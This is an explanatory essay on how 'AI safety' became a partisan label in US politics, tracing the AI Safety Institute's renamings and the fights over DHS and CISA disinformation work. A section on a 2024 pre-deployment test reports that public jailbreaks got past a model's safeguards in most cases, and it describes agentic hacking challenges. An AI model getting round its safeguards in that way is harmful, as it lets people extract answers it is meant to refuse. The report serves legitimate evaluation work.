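# The partisan coding of "AI safety" in US politics and its effect on the government's AI institute

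## What the AI Safety Institute was and what partisan coding means

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small federal office that tested the most capable AI models and wrote voluntary guidance on their dangers. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023, under President Joe Biden. From that year on, many Republicans in Washington came to treat the phrase "AI safety" as a cover for online censorship, "woke AI" (a conservative label for systems seen as favoring progressive positions on race, sex and similar subjects), the effective altruism movement, or Democratic regulation. Donald Trump's administration took "safety" out of the office's name in 2025 and renamed it again in 2026, but kept it open. The phrase's partisan associations may explain this treatment, but the office was also vulnerable because it had little money, no law establishing it, and a Democratic administration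 had created it.

### A measurement office without a statute

The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's home page describes work on atomic clocks, encryption standards and support for manufacturers, among other things. Private companies don't have to follow most of what it produces. A software company adopts a NIST encryption standard because it trusts the mathematics and expects its customers to trust it too. NIST therefore depends on people believing that its measurements would be the same under any president. If a large part of Congress or industry comes to see its guidance as one party's program, that guidance can lose users even if it is as sound as before. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation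 of American Scientists described the ideal as "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making policy for the public.

The announcement of the institute tied it to a Democratic president. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced it on November 1, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110 ("Biden's AI order" from here on), under a headline that began "At the Direction of President Biden". The institute's main jobs were to help develop standards for testing AI models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers.

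An executive order is a president's instruction to the agencies, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Congress had passed no law creating the institute. In July 2024 a Senate committee voted to give it one, and MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that without such a law the institute's existence beyond that year was in some doubt. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the US Code notes that CustomsMobile reprints. The institute continued after that, but no statute fixed its name or tasks. It also had a small budget. ABC News reported that as of November 2026 the body had $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

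The institute also could not compel companies to do anything. Section 4.2 of Biden's AI order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), instead directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president authority over industry for national defense. Until the Secretary set other thresholds, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

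NIST's role was to write the guidance for the safety tests whose results companies had to hand over, so critics were right to see regulation in the order. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) lists these mandatory reports first among the department's achievements and mentions a proposed rule to make them quarterly. The same list includes the institute's work, which made it easy to mistake that work and the reporting requirement for one program.

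### Guidelines, a consortium and testing agreements

The institute's first director was Elizabeth Kelly. By April 2024 the leadership also included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whose job was to design and run tests of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The following month Raimondo published a plan to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support the institutions that work on it. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* also acknowledged that the field lacked standardized metrics and mature testing methods. Someone therefore had to choose what to measure, which left the institute's work more open to suspicion than NIST's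 work on atomic clocks.

Much of the institute's early work was ordinary standards work. NIST (2023) invited companies and researchers to join a consortium on AI evaluation, which it considered a "core element" of the institute, and about 280 members had joined by autumn 2024. The institute also drafted guidelines, including a 2024 draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, that drew detailed comments from industry. One response was *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) from SIIA, a trade association of nearly 400 information companies. This kind of work has continued under the institute's later names. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it.

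The institute's access to unreleased models was more unusual. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described as the first of their kind. Each agreement set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

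This work continued after the administration changed. In May 2026 the body, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's directives. By that point it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what a model can do, not only what it will refuse to do.

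### Inside one test

In October 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortly before its release. They published their method in full (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Models have improved so much since then that the scores are out of date, but the procedure still gives a concrete idea of what "AI safety" meant inside the institute.

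Staff first ran practice tasks, read the results by hand and fixed faults in their own prompts and software. Then they ran the full set of tasks in four areas: biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

For its cyber test the US institute used 40 public challenges from professional-level hacking competitions. In each one the player has to exploit a weakness in a target system and find a hidden string of text, the "flag". The evaluators ran the model as an agent, which means that it could act and not merely answer questions. Each attempt went like this:

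1. The testing software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far.
2. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action, such as a command to inspect a file.
3. The software ran that command in a sealed-off virtual computer, added the output to the record, and went back to the beginning.

An attempt succeeded if the agent submitted the flag within 100 messages. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge. The upgraded Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges at least once (32.5%), against 35% for the best of three comparison models, a difference smaller than the measurement error. The competition records also allow a rough comparison with humans, because they show how long the first human team took on each challenge. None of the four models solved a challenge that took the first human team more than 75 minutes, and the hardest challenge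 took almost 25 hours.

The biology test had 1,166 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory work: reading DNA sequences, planning cloning procedures, troubleshooting protocols, and interpreting figures and tables from papers. The human experts who set the baseline could use outside tools on the sequence and cloning questions, so the evaluators gave the models a programming environment with biology software for those. Claude did slightly better than the experts on sequences, about as well on tables, and significantly worse on the other three sets. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that the test was far from a measure of danger, because its questions covered everyday research skills and not weapons knowledge. They suggested that a study of people doing real laboratory tasks with AI help would be more informative.

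NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that, in most cases, publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, got past the safeguards of the version that the US institute tested.

The evaluation's only consequence was that the institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release. They set no pass mark and could not block the release. The evaluators warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was or was not safe to release.

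### Two meanings of "AI safety"

In US politics, "AI safety" covers two kinds of concern. One is catastrophic risk from AI that helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that escapes its developers' control. The other is social harm, such as a hiring program that discriminates by race or large amounts of fabricated news. People can care about one and think the other is overblown. For example, a conservative who worries about Chinese hackers may see "bias mitigation" as an attempt to make software favor one political side.

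Biden's executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI covered both security risks and social harms such as discrimination. Its opening paragraph lists "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation" in the same sentence as risks to national security. The first of its eight principles covers security dangers from sources such as biotechnology and cyberattacks, and the fourth commits the administration to "advancing equity and civil rights".

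The detailed provisions in the Federal Register are more mixed than either side's summary suggests. Biden's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the kind of model that companies had to report, gives only catastrophic risks as examples, namely chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control. The instruction to NIST on evaluating capabilities also names cybersecurity and biosecurity in particular. But the definition of "red-teaming", the adversarial testing for which NIST had to write guidelines, includes the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". A reader could fairly conclude that the job included checking chatbots for discriminatory answers.

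The law firm Akin Gump told clients in *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute's remit would include "mitigating algorithmic discrimination" alongside testing models. In 2024 the institute and NIST published voluntary frameworks on AI risk. MeriTalk reported that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to the generative AI framework because it listed misinformation and "systemic biases" as risks. The Claude test, however, covered four areas, and neither bias nor misinformation was among them. Critics could therefore quote accurately from the founding documents, and defenders could do the same from the test reports.

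### Partisan coding and the evidence for it

Partisan coding happens when a term or institution comes to signal membership of one political side, whatever its content. In 2020, for example, many Americans came to see a face mask as a sign of how the wearer voted, even though masks work the same way for everyone.

An example of partisan coding is a senator opposing a voluntary testing office because of who founded it, or because "safety" sounds like the other party's word. If the same senator opposes compulsory reports because they burden small companies, that is a disagreement about policy, and the senator would presumably object to the reports under any name. Speeches usually contain both kinds of objection, so a single quotation proves little.

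The strength of the evidence depends on who makes the association, where they make it and what follows. A committee chair can do more with the association than a columnist can. A party platform or an executive order carries more weight than a remark in an interview because it commits an organization rather than one person. What follows matters most, such as a lost vote, a budget cut or a dismissal, along with whether a more ordinary cause would explain it equally well. For example, new presidents replace their predecessors' programs and appointees in every field.

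In mid-2024, the partisan association with AI safety was public but had not yet decided a committee vote. At the July 2024 committee meeting, Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, attacked the bill in open session for codifying "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials". The Republican platform of that summer already promised to repeal Biden's AI order for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". Yet the committee approved the bill on a voice vote, and according to MeriTalk its sponsors included the Republicans Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker.

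### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good they can. Its causes include global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes. Many members hold some form of longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions now. Partly for that reason, some give priority to catastrophic risk from AI. A person can worry about that risk without being a longtermist or an effective altruist. The largest funder with ties to EA is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

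### Names and directors

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the date of the 2025 renaming. The current name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) covers. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the latest director's departure.

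- **November 1, 2023:** US AI Safety Institute (AISI)
- **February 2024:** Elizabeth Kelly named director
- **June 3, 2025:** Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)
- **April 2026:** Collin Burns, director for a few days
- **Spring to July 2026:** Chris Fall, director
- **Since July 2026:** no permanent director; the head of NIST is acting director
- **Autumn 2026:** Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)

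## The attacks on Homeland Security's disinformation work

Many Republicans distrusted the word "disinformation" before they distrusted "AI safety". They made their case against two bodies in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). One was the Disinformation Governance Board, a coordinating committee that DHS announced in April 2022 and abolished that August. The other was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose initials resemble CAISI's. CISA defends federal networks and helps states and companies protect systems such as power grids and voting machines, and misinformation was a small part of its work. The critics had better evidence against CISA than against the board, but their best evidence of government pressure concerned the White House.

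### The board and its charter

In September 2021 two DHS officials, Robert Silvers and Samantha Vinograd, sent Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas a memo about disinformation work that several parts of the department were already doing. CISA, for example, had run a "Rumor Control" website during the 2020 election. The memo offered Mayorkas three options: let each part of the department continue on its own, set up a board to write common rules, or appoint a coordinator with more central control. It recommended the board, partly to protect privacy and free speech, and Mayorkas agreed. Two Republican senators, Grassley and Hawley (2022), obtained the memo and the board's charter from whistleblowers and made them public by attaching them to a letter of protest.

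Under the charter, nine parts of the department had seats on the board, including CISA, the privacy office and the civil rights office. The policy office and the general counsel's office supplied the co-chairs. Members would meet at least once a quarter for two years and vote when they couldn't agree. They would review the department's existing rules, write guidance on matters such as privacy and contracts, and coordinate its dealings with companies, nonprofits and other agencies. Operations stayed with CISA and the other members. The charter gave the board no power to make a platform remove a post.

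Even so, Grassley and Hawley pointed out that the board was more than the "working group" Mayorkas had described to a Senate committee. The 2021 memo had proposed a board with no part in coordinating operations, but the charter made it the department's "central forum" for governing and coordinating disinformation work, and the department's point of contact with the private sector. Members also had to coordinate their funding proposals with the board.

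The board's subject was harder to defend than its powers. It covered "MDM", short for misinformation, disinformation and malinformation. CISA defined malinformation as information "based on fact, but used out of context to mislead, harm, or manipulate", so an accurate statement could qualify if officials thought someone was using it misleadingly. Silvers and Vinograd had seen this danger and wrote that DHS should not be an "all-purpose arbiter of truth" and should keep to areas with "clear, objective facts". But they gave medical evidence about COVID-19 as an example of one such area, and their list of harmful disinformation included claims about how well masks work. Americans were arguing about both along party lines, so the senators reasonably asked who would decide which facts were clear.

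The same release included draft briefing notes for a meeting between Silvers and two Twitter executives planned for April 28, 2022. Silvers was to discuss "operationalizing public-private partnerships" and invite Twitter to join exchanges of analysis on domestic extremism and irregular migration. The senators could not establish whether the meeting took place. They also quoted a DHS strategy document that proposed giving technology companies information so the companies could "remove content at their discretion and consistent with their terms of service".

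A White House spokesman said that the board had nothing to do with "removing content from anywhere" (quoted in First Amendment Coalition, 2022). This fairly described the board's own powers, but it left out that CISA, one of the board's members, had been passing posts to platforms during elections.

### Three weeks in spring 2022

DHS introduced the board badly. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the news first appeared on April 27 in the last section of a Politico newsletter. Mayorkas discussed disinformation at a congressional hearing the same day, when asked about falsehoods aimed at communities of color. The department gave few details of what the board would do, and *How DHS's disinformation board fell victim to misinformation* (Bond, 2022) attributes much of the fear that it would police online speech to this lack of detail. Republicans called it a "Ministry of Truth", after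 the propaganda department in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Mayorkas replied that the board was only advisory, but the nickname was already established.

The board's executive director, Nina Jankowicz, was an expert on Russian information operations who had advised the Ukrainian government. Her critics went through her old posts and interviews. Grassley and Hawley cited a 2016 tweet repeating a claim, later debunked, that Trump had a secret server to communicate with a Russian bank. They also cited her remark that people should view the laptop of Hunter Biden, the president's son, as a "Trump campaign product". News organizations later verified material from the laptop. Reason's *Nina Jankowicz's Faulty Record, Not Her Critics, Doomed the Disinformation Board* (2022) made a libertarian case against her record.

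Her formal role was limited to proposing agenda items, running a steering group that had no vote, and carrying out the board's decisions. But the public knew almost nothing else about the board, so her posts became the most concrete evidence of what it might treat as false. Merchant and Seitz (2022), in *New 'disinformation' board paused amid free-speech questions*, reported that she had also faced a wave of violent threats. On May 18, three weeks after the announcement, DHS paused the board and she resigned.

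Mayorkas then asked Michael Chertoff, who had run the department under George W. Bush, and Jamie Gorelick, a deputy attorney general under Bill Clinton, to review the idea. Their subcommittee found "no need for a separate Disinformation Governance Board" (Bloomberg Government, *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board*, 2022). It added that DHS still had to be able to deal with disinformation that threatened national security (Free Speech Project, *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation*). Mayorkas abolished the board on August 24 (CNN, 2022).

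Opposition to the board came mainly from the right, but some critics had no partisan motive. Crime and Justice News' *Homeland Security Agency Cancels Disinformation Board* summarized a Wall Street Journal account in which the critics also included civil liberties advocates and some current and former officials.

The damage went further than the board. In November 2022 ProPublica published an account based partly on interviews with eight current and former DHS officials. Jankowicz told its reporters that the department had "paused all the work on disinformation, not just the board". DHS also scrapped a related project weeks after officials had argued for it, saying "Time is of the essence".

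In an audit published in August 2022, the department's inspector general reached almost the opposite conclusion from the critics, finding that DHS could not effectively counter disinformation campaigns without a more unified approach. That same month, Mayorkas abolished the body he had set up to coordinate this work.

### How CISA passed posts to platforms

CISA's work on misinformation began under Trump. DHS set up a Countering Foreign Influence Task Force in March 2018, before that year's midterm elections, and the task force later became part of CISA. In January 2021 CISA turned it into a misinformation, disinformation and malinformation (MDM) team, which covered domestic as well as foreign sources. The inspector general counted 15 part-time and full-time staff.

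*The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a report from Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee, makes the fullest case against this team. Its subtitle calls CISA "the Thought Police", and it is plainly one-sided. But it also draws on emails, companies' replies to the committee and the sworn testimony of Brian Scully, who led the team, and this material is useful despite the report's slant.

CISA called its main activity in 2020 "switchboarding". A state or local election official who saw a false post about voting could email it to CISA, which would forward it to the platform. In one case a Maryland official sent Scully a few tweets about mail-in ballots. Scully passed them to Twitter, which promised to escalate them and later confirmed that it had acted on them under its own policies.

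Scully testified that his team did not check whether a post came from a foreigner or an American. He expected the companies to decide under their own rules, but he accepted that they would not have moderated the posts if nobody had pointed them out. The Senate Commerce Committee describes this as directing companies to censor. The Maryland emails seem closer to referrals, although a company may find it harder to ignore a referral from a federal security agency than one from a stranger.

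It is unclear how many posts CISA forwarded. The committee said the agency kept a tracker but did not hand it over. CISA stopped switchboarding in early 2022, before DHS announced the board. Scully said the work took too many resources, so the decision was not a concession on free speech.

The Election Integrity Partnership tracked rumors about the 2020 vote. Its members were the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington, the analytics company Graphika and the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Stanford students interning at CISA came up with the idea after noticing that most election offices could not monitor social media. Stanford researchers presented the plan to CISA in July 2020, and the interns later worked on the project.

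In the two months before the election, the partnership sent platforms more than 600 "tickets", case files that could each contain several posts. The Senate Commerce Committee describes the tickets as requests to remove content. According to the partnership's final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), platforms acted on 35% of the links it reported to them. They removed 13% and labeled most of the other 22%.

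The researchers flagged about 3,000 tweets to Twitter. Critics often cited a much larger number, 22 million, which is roughly how many tweets the researchers collected afterward to study the spread of election rumors. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that platforms were obeying orders on a massive scale. Still, some people did lose posts after a report from a group that CISA had helped bring about.

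The partnership may have had more influence on the platforms' rules than on individual posts. In August 2020 it published ratings of the platforms' election policies, and several companies then tightened those policies. The committee sees this as successful pressure. But advocacy groups often publish ratings, and whether these ratings raise a constitutional problem depends on how much the government supported them.

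The committee points to a $3 million National Science Foundation grant to the two universities, which they received in summer 2021, too late to pay for the 2020 tickets. It also notes that the government, mainly DHS, gave $38.1 million in 2022 and $43 million in 2023 to the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that took reports of false posts from election officials. Those sums are a poor measure of spending on misinformation, because the center also provided election offices with cybersecurity services.

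### The argument over CISA's authority

Congress created CISA in 2018 to protect computer systems and critical infrastructure, and the law did not mention misinformation. In January 2024 Cruz's staff asked DHS which statute authorized the work. DHS did not reply until May, and it cited none. A CISA official told the staff that he could not cite the code because he was not a lawyer, but that the agency's authority was sufficient. Jen Easterly, CISA's director under Biden, had once called "our cognitive infrastructure" the most critical infrastructure, but Scully declined to make the same claim under oath.

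I find this the critics' strongest point against CISA itself, and some of the agency's partners had made it already.

The Election Integrity Partnership wrote in 2021 that no federal agency focused on, or had authority over, election misinformation from domestic sources. Renée DiResta, a researcher at the Stanford observatory, spoke of "very real First Amendment questions". The national associations of secretaries of state and of state election directors, whose members switchboarding was supposed to help, recommended that CISA stop working on election misinformation.

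CISA also handled its inspector general poorly. In June 2021 the auditors asked CISA for its contacts at social media companies. The agency did not supply them, and the auditors dropped the request three weeks later. In a group chat among the companies, a Meta executive passed on CISA's warning that the audit would be "a pretty tricky context for us to answer questions".

In June 2023 Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee put much of this material into a report, *The Weaponization of CISA*, which accused the agency of colluding with technology companies and "disinformation" partners to censor Americans. Easterly answered, and repeated a year later, that CISA "does not and has never censored speech", as quoted in ABC News' *The Supreme Court rules for Biden administration in a social media dispute*. The researchers replied that the partnership was their own project, that platforms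 made their own decisions, and that the First Amendment protects a private citizen who reports a post.

The researchers' reply is persuasive if a group acts on its own, but weaker if officials use the group to do what the Constitution forbids them to do themselves. Deciding which happened requires evidence about particular officials, companies and posts, and the Supreme Court found little of it.

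### What the Supreme Court decided

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies, alleging that the government had pressured platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. A district judge ordered much of the government to stop such contacts with platforms while the case went on. The Fifth Circuit appeals court narrowed the order. It first found that CISA had not coerced anyone, then reissued its opinion a few weeks later with the opposite finding and no explanation, according to Techdirt's *Supreme Court Sees Through The Nonsense, Rejects Lower Courts' Rulings*.

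In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three on June 26, 2024. It decided the case only on standing, the rule about who may bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that can be traced to the defendant and that a court order would probably remedy. Because these plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, they also had to show a substantial risk that officials would soon cause a platform to restrict them again.

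None of the plaintiffs did so. Platforms had begun restricting their COVID-19 posts before the officials started contacting the platforms. Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, attributed Twitter's action against him to the FBI's influence on its hacked-material policy, but his own declaration showed that Twitter had applied a rule about private images. The Court also found no evidence that his injuries were likely traceable to CISA. Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest, but the officials' intense contacts with the platforms in 2021 had mostly subsided by the time she sued in 2022.

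Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion accepted that officials had "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices" but left open whether any official had violated the First Amendment. Four weeks earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the Court had unanimously reaffirmed that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it. *Murthy* did not settle whether these contacts were persuasion or coercion, or whether strong encouragement without a threat could also be unlawful.

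Commentators on both sides read more into the ruling than the Court decided. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Rejects Conspiracy Theory Behind Murthy v Missouri* treated it as a rebuke to the plaintiffs and their allies. The Court did criticize the Fifth Circuit's handling of the evidence, but a decision on standing cannot clear an agency of wrongdoing. *Americans' Right to Speak Suffers a Body Blow From Supreme Court* (Fitzhenry and von Spakovsky, 2024) treated the government's "coordinated censorship" as an established fact, but the Court had not found that it occurred.

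Alito (2024), dissenting in *Murthy v. Missouri* with Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, argued that high officials had "continuously harried and implicitly threatened Facebook" for months over COVID-19 posts, and that Facebook had repeatedly given in.

Two months later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta, supported part of that account. In a letter of August 26, 2024 to Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, he wrote that Biden administration officials had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months to censor certain COVID-19 content". He called the pressure wrong and regretted that Meta had not spoken out more. He also wrote that the decisions to remove posts had been Meta's own. Zuckerberg had reason to want good relations with Jordan, who had subpoenaed the company, but his account fits the court record that Alito described.

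The letter is strong evidence that the White House pressured Facebook about the pandemic, but it is not evidence about switchboarding and did not accuse CISA of anything. In political argument, though, "the censorship regime" came to mean the White House, the FBI, CISA and the university researchers together, so people treated proof against one of them as proof against all of them.

### Closures and cuts

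The researchers were among the first to stop or reduce their work. By mid-2024, after lawsuits, subpoenas and heavy legal costs, Stanford had cut back its Internet Observatory, and the Election Integrity Partnership did not return for that year's presidential election.

The next office to close was the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had about 120 staff and a budget of roughly $61 million to counter foreign propaganda. Conservatives objected to its grant of about $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that had separately rated mostly conservative and libertarian American outlets as the riskiest sources of disinformation. The center closed in December 2024, while Biden was still president, because Congress did not renew its authority. Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut its smaller successor in April 2025.

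On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*. In it, he prohibited federal employees from unconstitutionally restricting Americans' speech and directed the attorney general to investigate agencies' conduct under Biden. The Constitution already barred such restrictions, but the order also made the critics' account of the Biden years official policy.

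CISA ended its remaining work on misinformation within weeks. In February 2025 it put staff who had done such work on leave, and in March it cut about $10 million in annual funding for the Center for Internet Security, including funding for the center's service for election offices. In April Trump signed a memorandum ordering an investigation of Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, whom he had fired in 2020 after Krebs vouched for the security of that year's election. The memorandum also called for a review of CISA's conduct over the previous six years.

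The White House then proposed cutting CISA's budget by $491 million, about a sixth, saying the agency had been "more focused on censorship than on protecting the Nation's critical systems". House appropriators favored a much smaller cut. CISA's workforce fell from about 3,400 at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 at the start of 2026. The dispute over a 15-person team cannot explain all of that loss, since the administration was shrinking agencies across the government. But the dispute gave the White House a reason to single out CISA and made the agency harder for Republicans to defend.

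### From a vague harm to closure

These episodes had a common sequence, although I doubt that anyone planned it.

Officials began by loosely defining the harm they wanted to prevent. The loosest category was "malinformation", which could include true statements. Critics needed only a few disputed examples to argue that the government was policing opinion. A government body then took charge of countering the harm, which turned an argument about who was right into one about state power.

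DHS and CISA worked with universities and nonprofits because those groups had skills and freedoms that the agencies lacked. To critics, these partnerships looked like a way around the Constitution. Investigators could also use the partners' grants, emails and staff lists to map the network of people and organizations involved.

Critics then singled out people to represent each organization, choosing Jankowicz for the board and, at various times, Krebs, Easterly and Kate Starbird for CISA. Starbird, a University of Washington professor, led an advisory subcommittee on misinformation, and the Senate Commerce Committee quoted her anti-Trump posts. An old post is much easier to understand than a charter, and it suggests how its author might use a vaguely defined power.

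The board had no statute, no record of useful work and hardly any public supporters, so it was gone in four months. CISA lost its misinformation program and many of its staff, but it survived because it had a statute and duties that both parties valued. In its report on CISA, Cruz's committee urged Congress to put guardrails on CAISI, "formerly known as the AI Safety Institute", before considering any new federal regulation of AI.

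## How AI safety was linked to censorship

By 2024 many critics of the government's disinformation work were arguing that officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts would now decide what chatbots could tell people and would call this "safety". Ted Cruz made this argument in a letter to the think tank RAND on September 13, 2024, and Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee made it in a report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, on December 18. Both drew on a real precedent, the Biden White House's pressure on Facebook over COVID-19 posts, but offered much weaker evidence that the AI Safety Institute was doing anything similar.

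### Cruz's letter to RAND

RAND does research for federal agencies, and it had helped the White House with Biden's AI order. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to ask about that help. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The Biden administration censored social media in the name of preventing "various, subjective, and amorphous harms".
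2. It could have controlled social media more easily by regulating the industry "in its infancy", and AI gives it a second chance.
3. It justifies AI rules with the same vague harms, above all disinformation.
4. Biden's AI order supplies the means, because developers must report how well their models meet NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards".
5. The people and organizations that shaped the order also helped with the censorship of social media.

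The government could then "determine, at the technology's outset, what content Americans can see and share".

Cruz had some good evidence about social media, though he overstated what the courts had found. He took the phrase "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" from a dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Supreme Court decided only on standing. Beyond the pandemic, he cited a news report that Biden's climate adviser, Gina McCarthy, had urged technology companies to take down posts about climate change. His claim about a second chance is a guess at motive, and he cited no official who had given that reason.

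At the end of the letter, Cruz asked RAND to name everyone who had advised the government on the order and everyone it had hired from the government since then. He also asked for a list of every federal grant or contract since January 2021 relating to "misinformation, malinformation, disinformation, or AI". That list would include a RAND study of AI and bioweapons as well as a study of election rumors.

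### The House report's two threats

The House staff described two ways AI could threaten free speech. In one, platforms or governments use AI to find and suppress posts much faster than human moderators could. In the other, officials influence AI developers so that their models refuse to answer some questions or give only approved answers. The second kind of censorship would be harder to notice than a deleted post, because a chatbot's user may never learn that a different answer was possible.

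Much of the evidence for the first threat came from a staff report the committee had released in February 2024. The report was about the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds a large share of university research. Through a program called Track F, the NSF had paid for tools to help people and platforms deal with misinformation. The Washington Times (2024) put the total at nearly $40 million. That is consistent with the testimony of Katelynn Richardson, a Daily Caller News Foundation reporter, who said that 12 projects received $750,000 each and that six of them then received another $5 million each.

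The most damaging evidence was the researchers' own words. At a hearing on February 6, Jim Jordan read from notes of the University of Michigan's pitch for a tool called WiseDex. The team had offered to help platforms by "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Jordan also quoted proposals that singled out veterans, older adults and rural communities as needing help with misinformation. One described people who treat "the Bible and the Constitution as sacred" and prefer primary sources to expert consensus. Conservatives understandably took this as contempt. Jordan added that the NSF had considered blacklisting conservative media.

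In the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), Norman Eisen, a Brookings Institution fellow and former ambassador, replied that, on a quick reading, much of the material looked like legitimate sponsorship of research. The documents show that some researchers wanted platforms to use their tools, but not that the tools removed anyone's lawful posts. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) reported no evidence of such removals for the misinformation studies that the Pentagon, the National Institutes of Health and the NSF later stopped funding. Those studies included work on ways to evade censors in China and a tool for detecting fabricated videos. The NSF announced in April 2025 that it would end its misinformation grants, Indicator reported.

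The NSF is a separate agency from NIST, and Track F did not involve testing models for dangerous capabilities, but Republicans quickly connected the two subjects. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, used the same five minutes of questions to attack the grants and Biden's AI order, which he described as an attempt "to ban math and powerful computers". He later entered into the record a one-page bill to defund the grants. The committee also reposted a news story under the headline *Biden’s AI plan to censor you revealed*, although the story was about research grants.

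For the second threat, the House staff cited the institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that federal officials were gaining influence over models before the public could use them. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee, later combined the two reports' claims in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. She wrote that taxpayers were funding "a powerful AI censorship regime" while the government also sought control over the technology.

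Some House Republicans approached AI differently. One day before *Censorship's Next Frontier* appeared, a bipartisan group of House members published a report that recommended both promoting AI and setting guardrails on it. The report contained more than 150 findings and recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024).

### Lukianoff's case against regulation

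The most careful version of the free speech argument at the February hearing came from Greg Lukianoff. He runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a nonpartisan group that defends speakers of all political views, and he told the subcommittee that he was on the left himself. He feared that a "regulatory panic" would let a few people decide for everyone else what they could say or ask, with safety or alignment as the justification. (Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend.)

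Lukianoff argued that heavy regulation could make censorship easier even if no one in government was planning it. He reasoned that such regulation is expensive to comply with, so it favors a handful of large companies. If most people then get their information from those companies' models, any bias in the models spreads widely, and a government that wants to shape the answers has only a few companies to pressure. He thought many competing models would be the best protection. Cruz similarly wrote that the order would protect established AI companies.

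When Massie invited him to condemn Biden's order, Lukianoff said he liked parts of it. He objected to its assumption that hate speech should be regulated. In his experience, people on university campuses had applied that label to quite moderate opinions.

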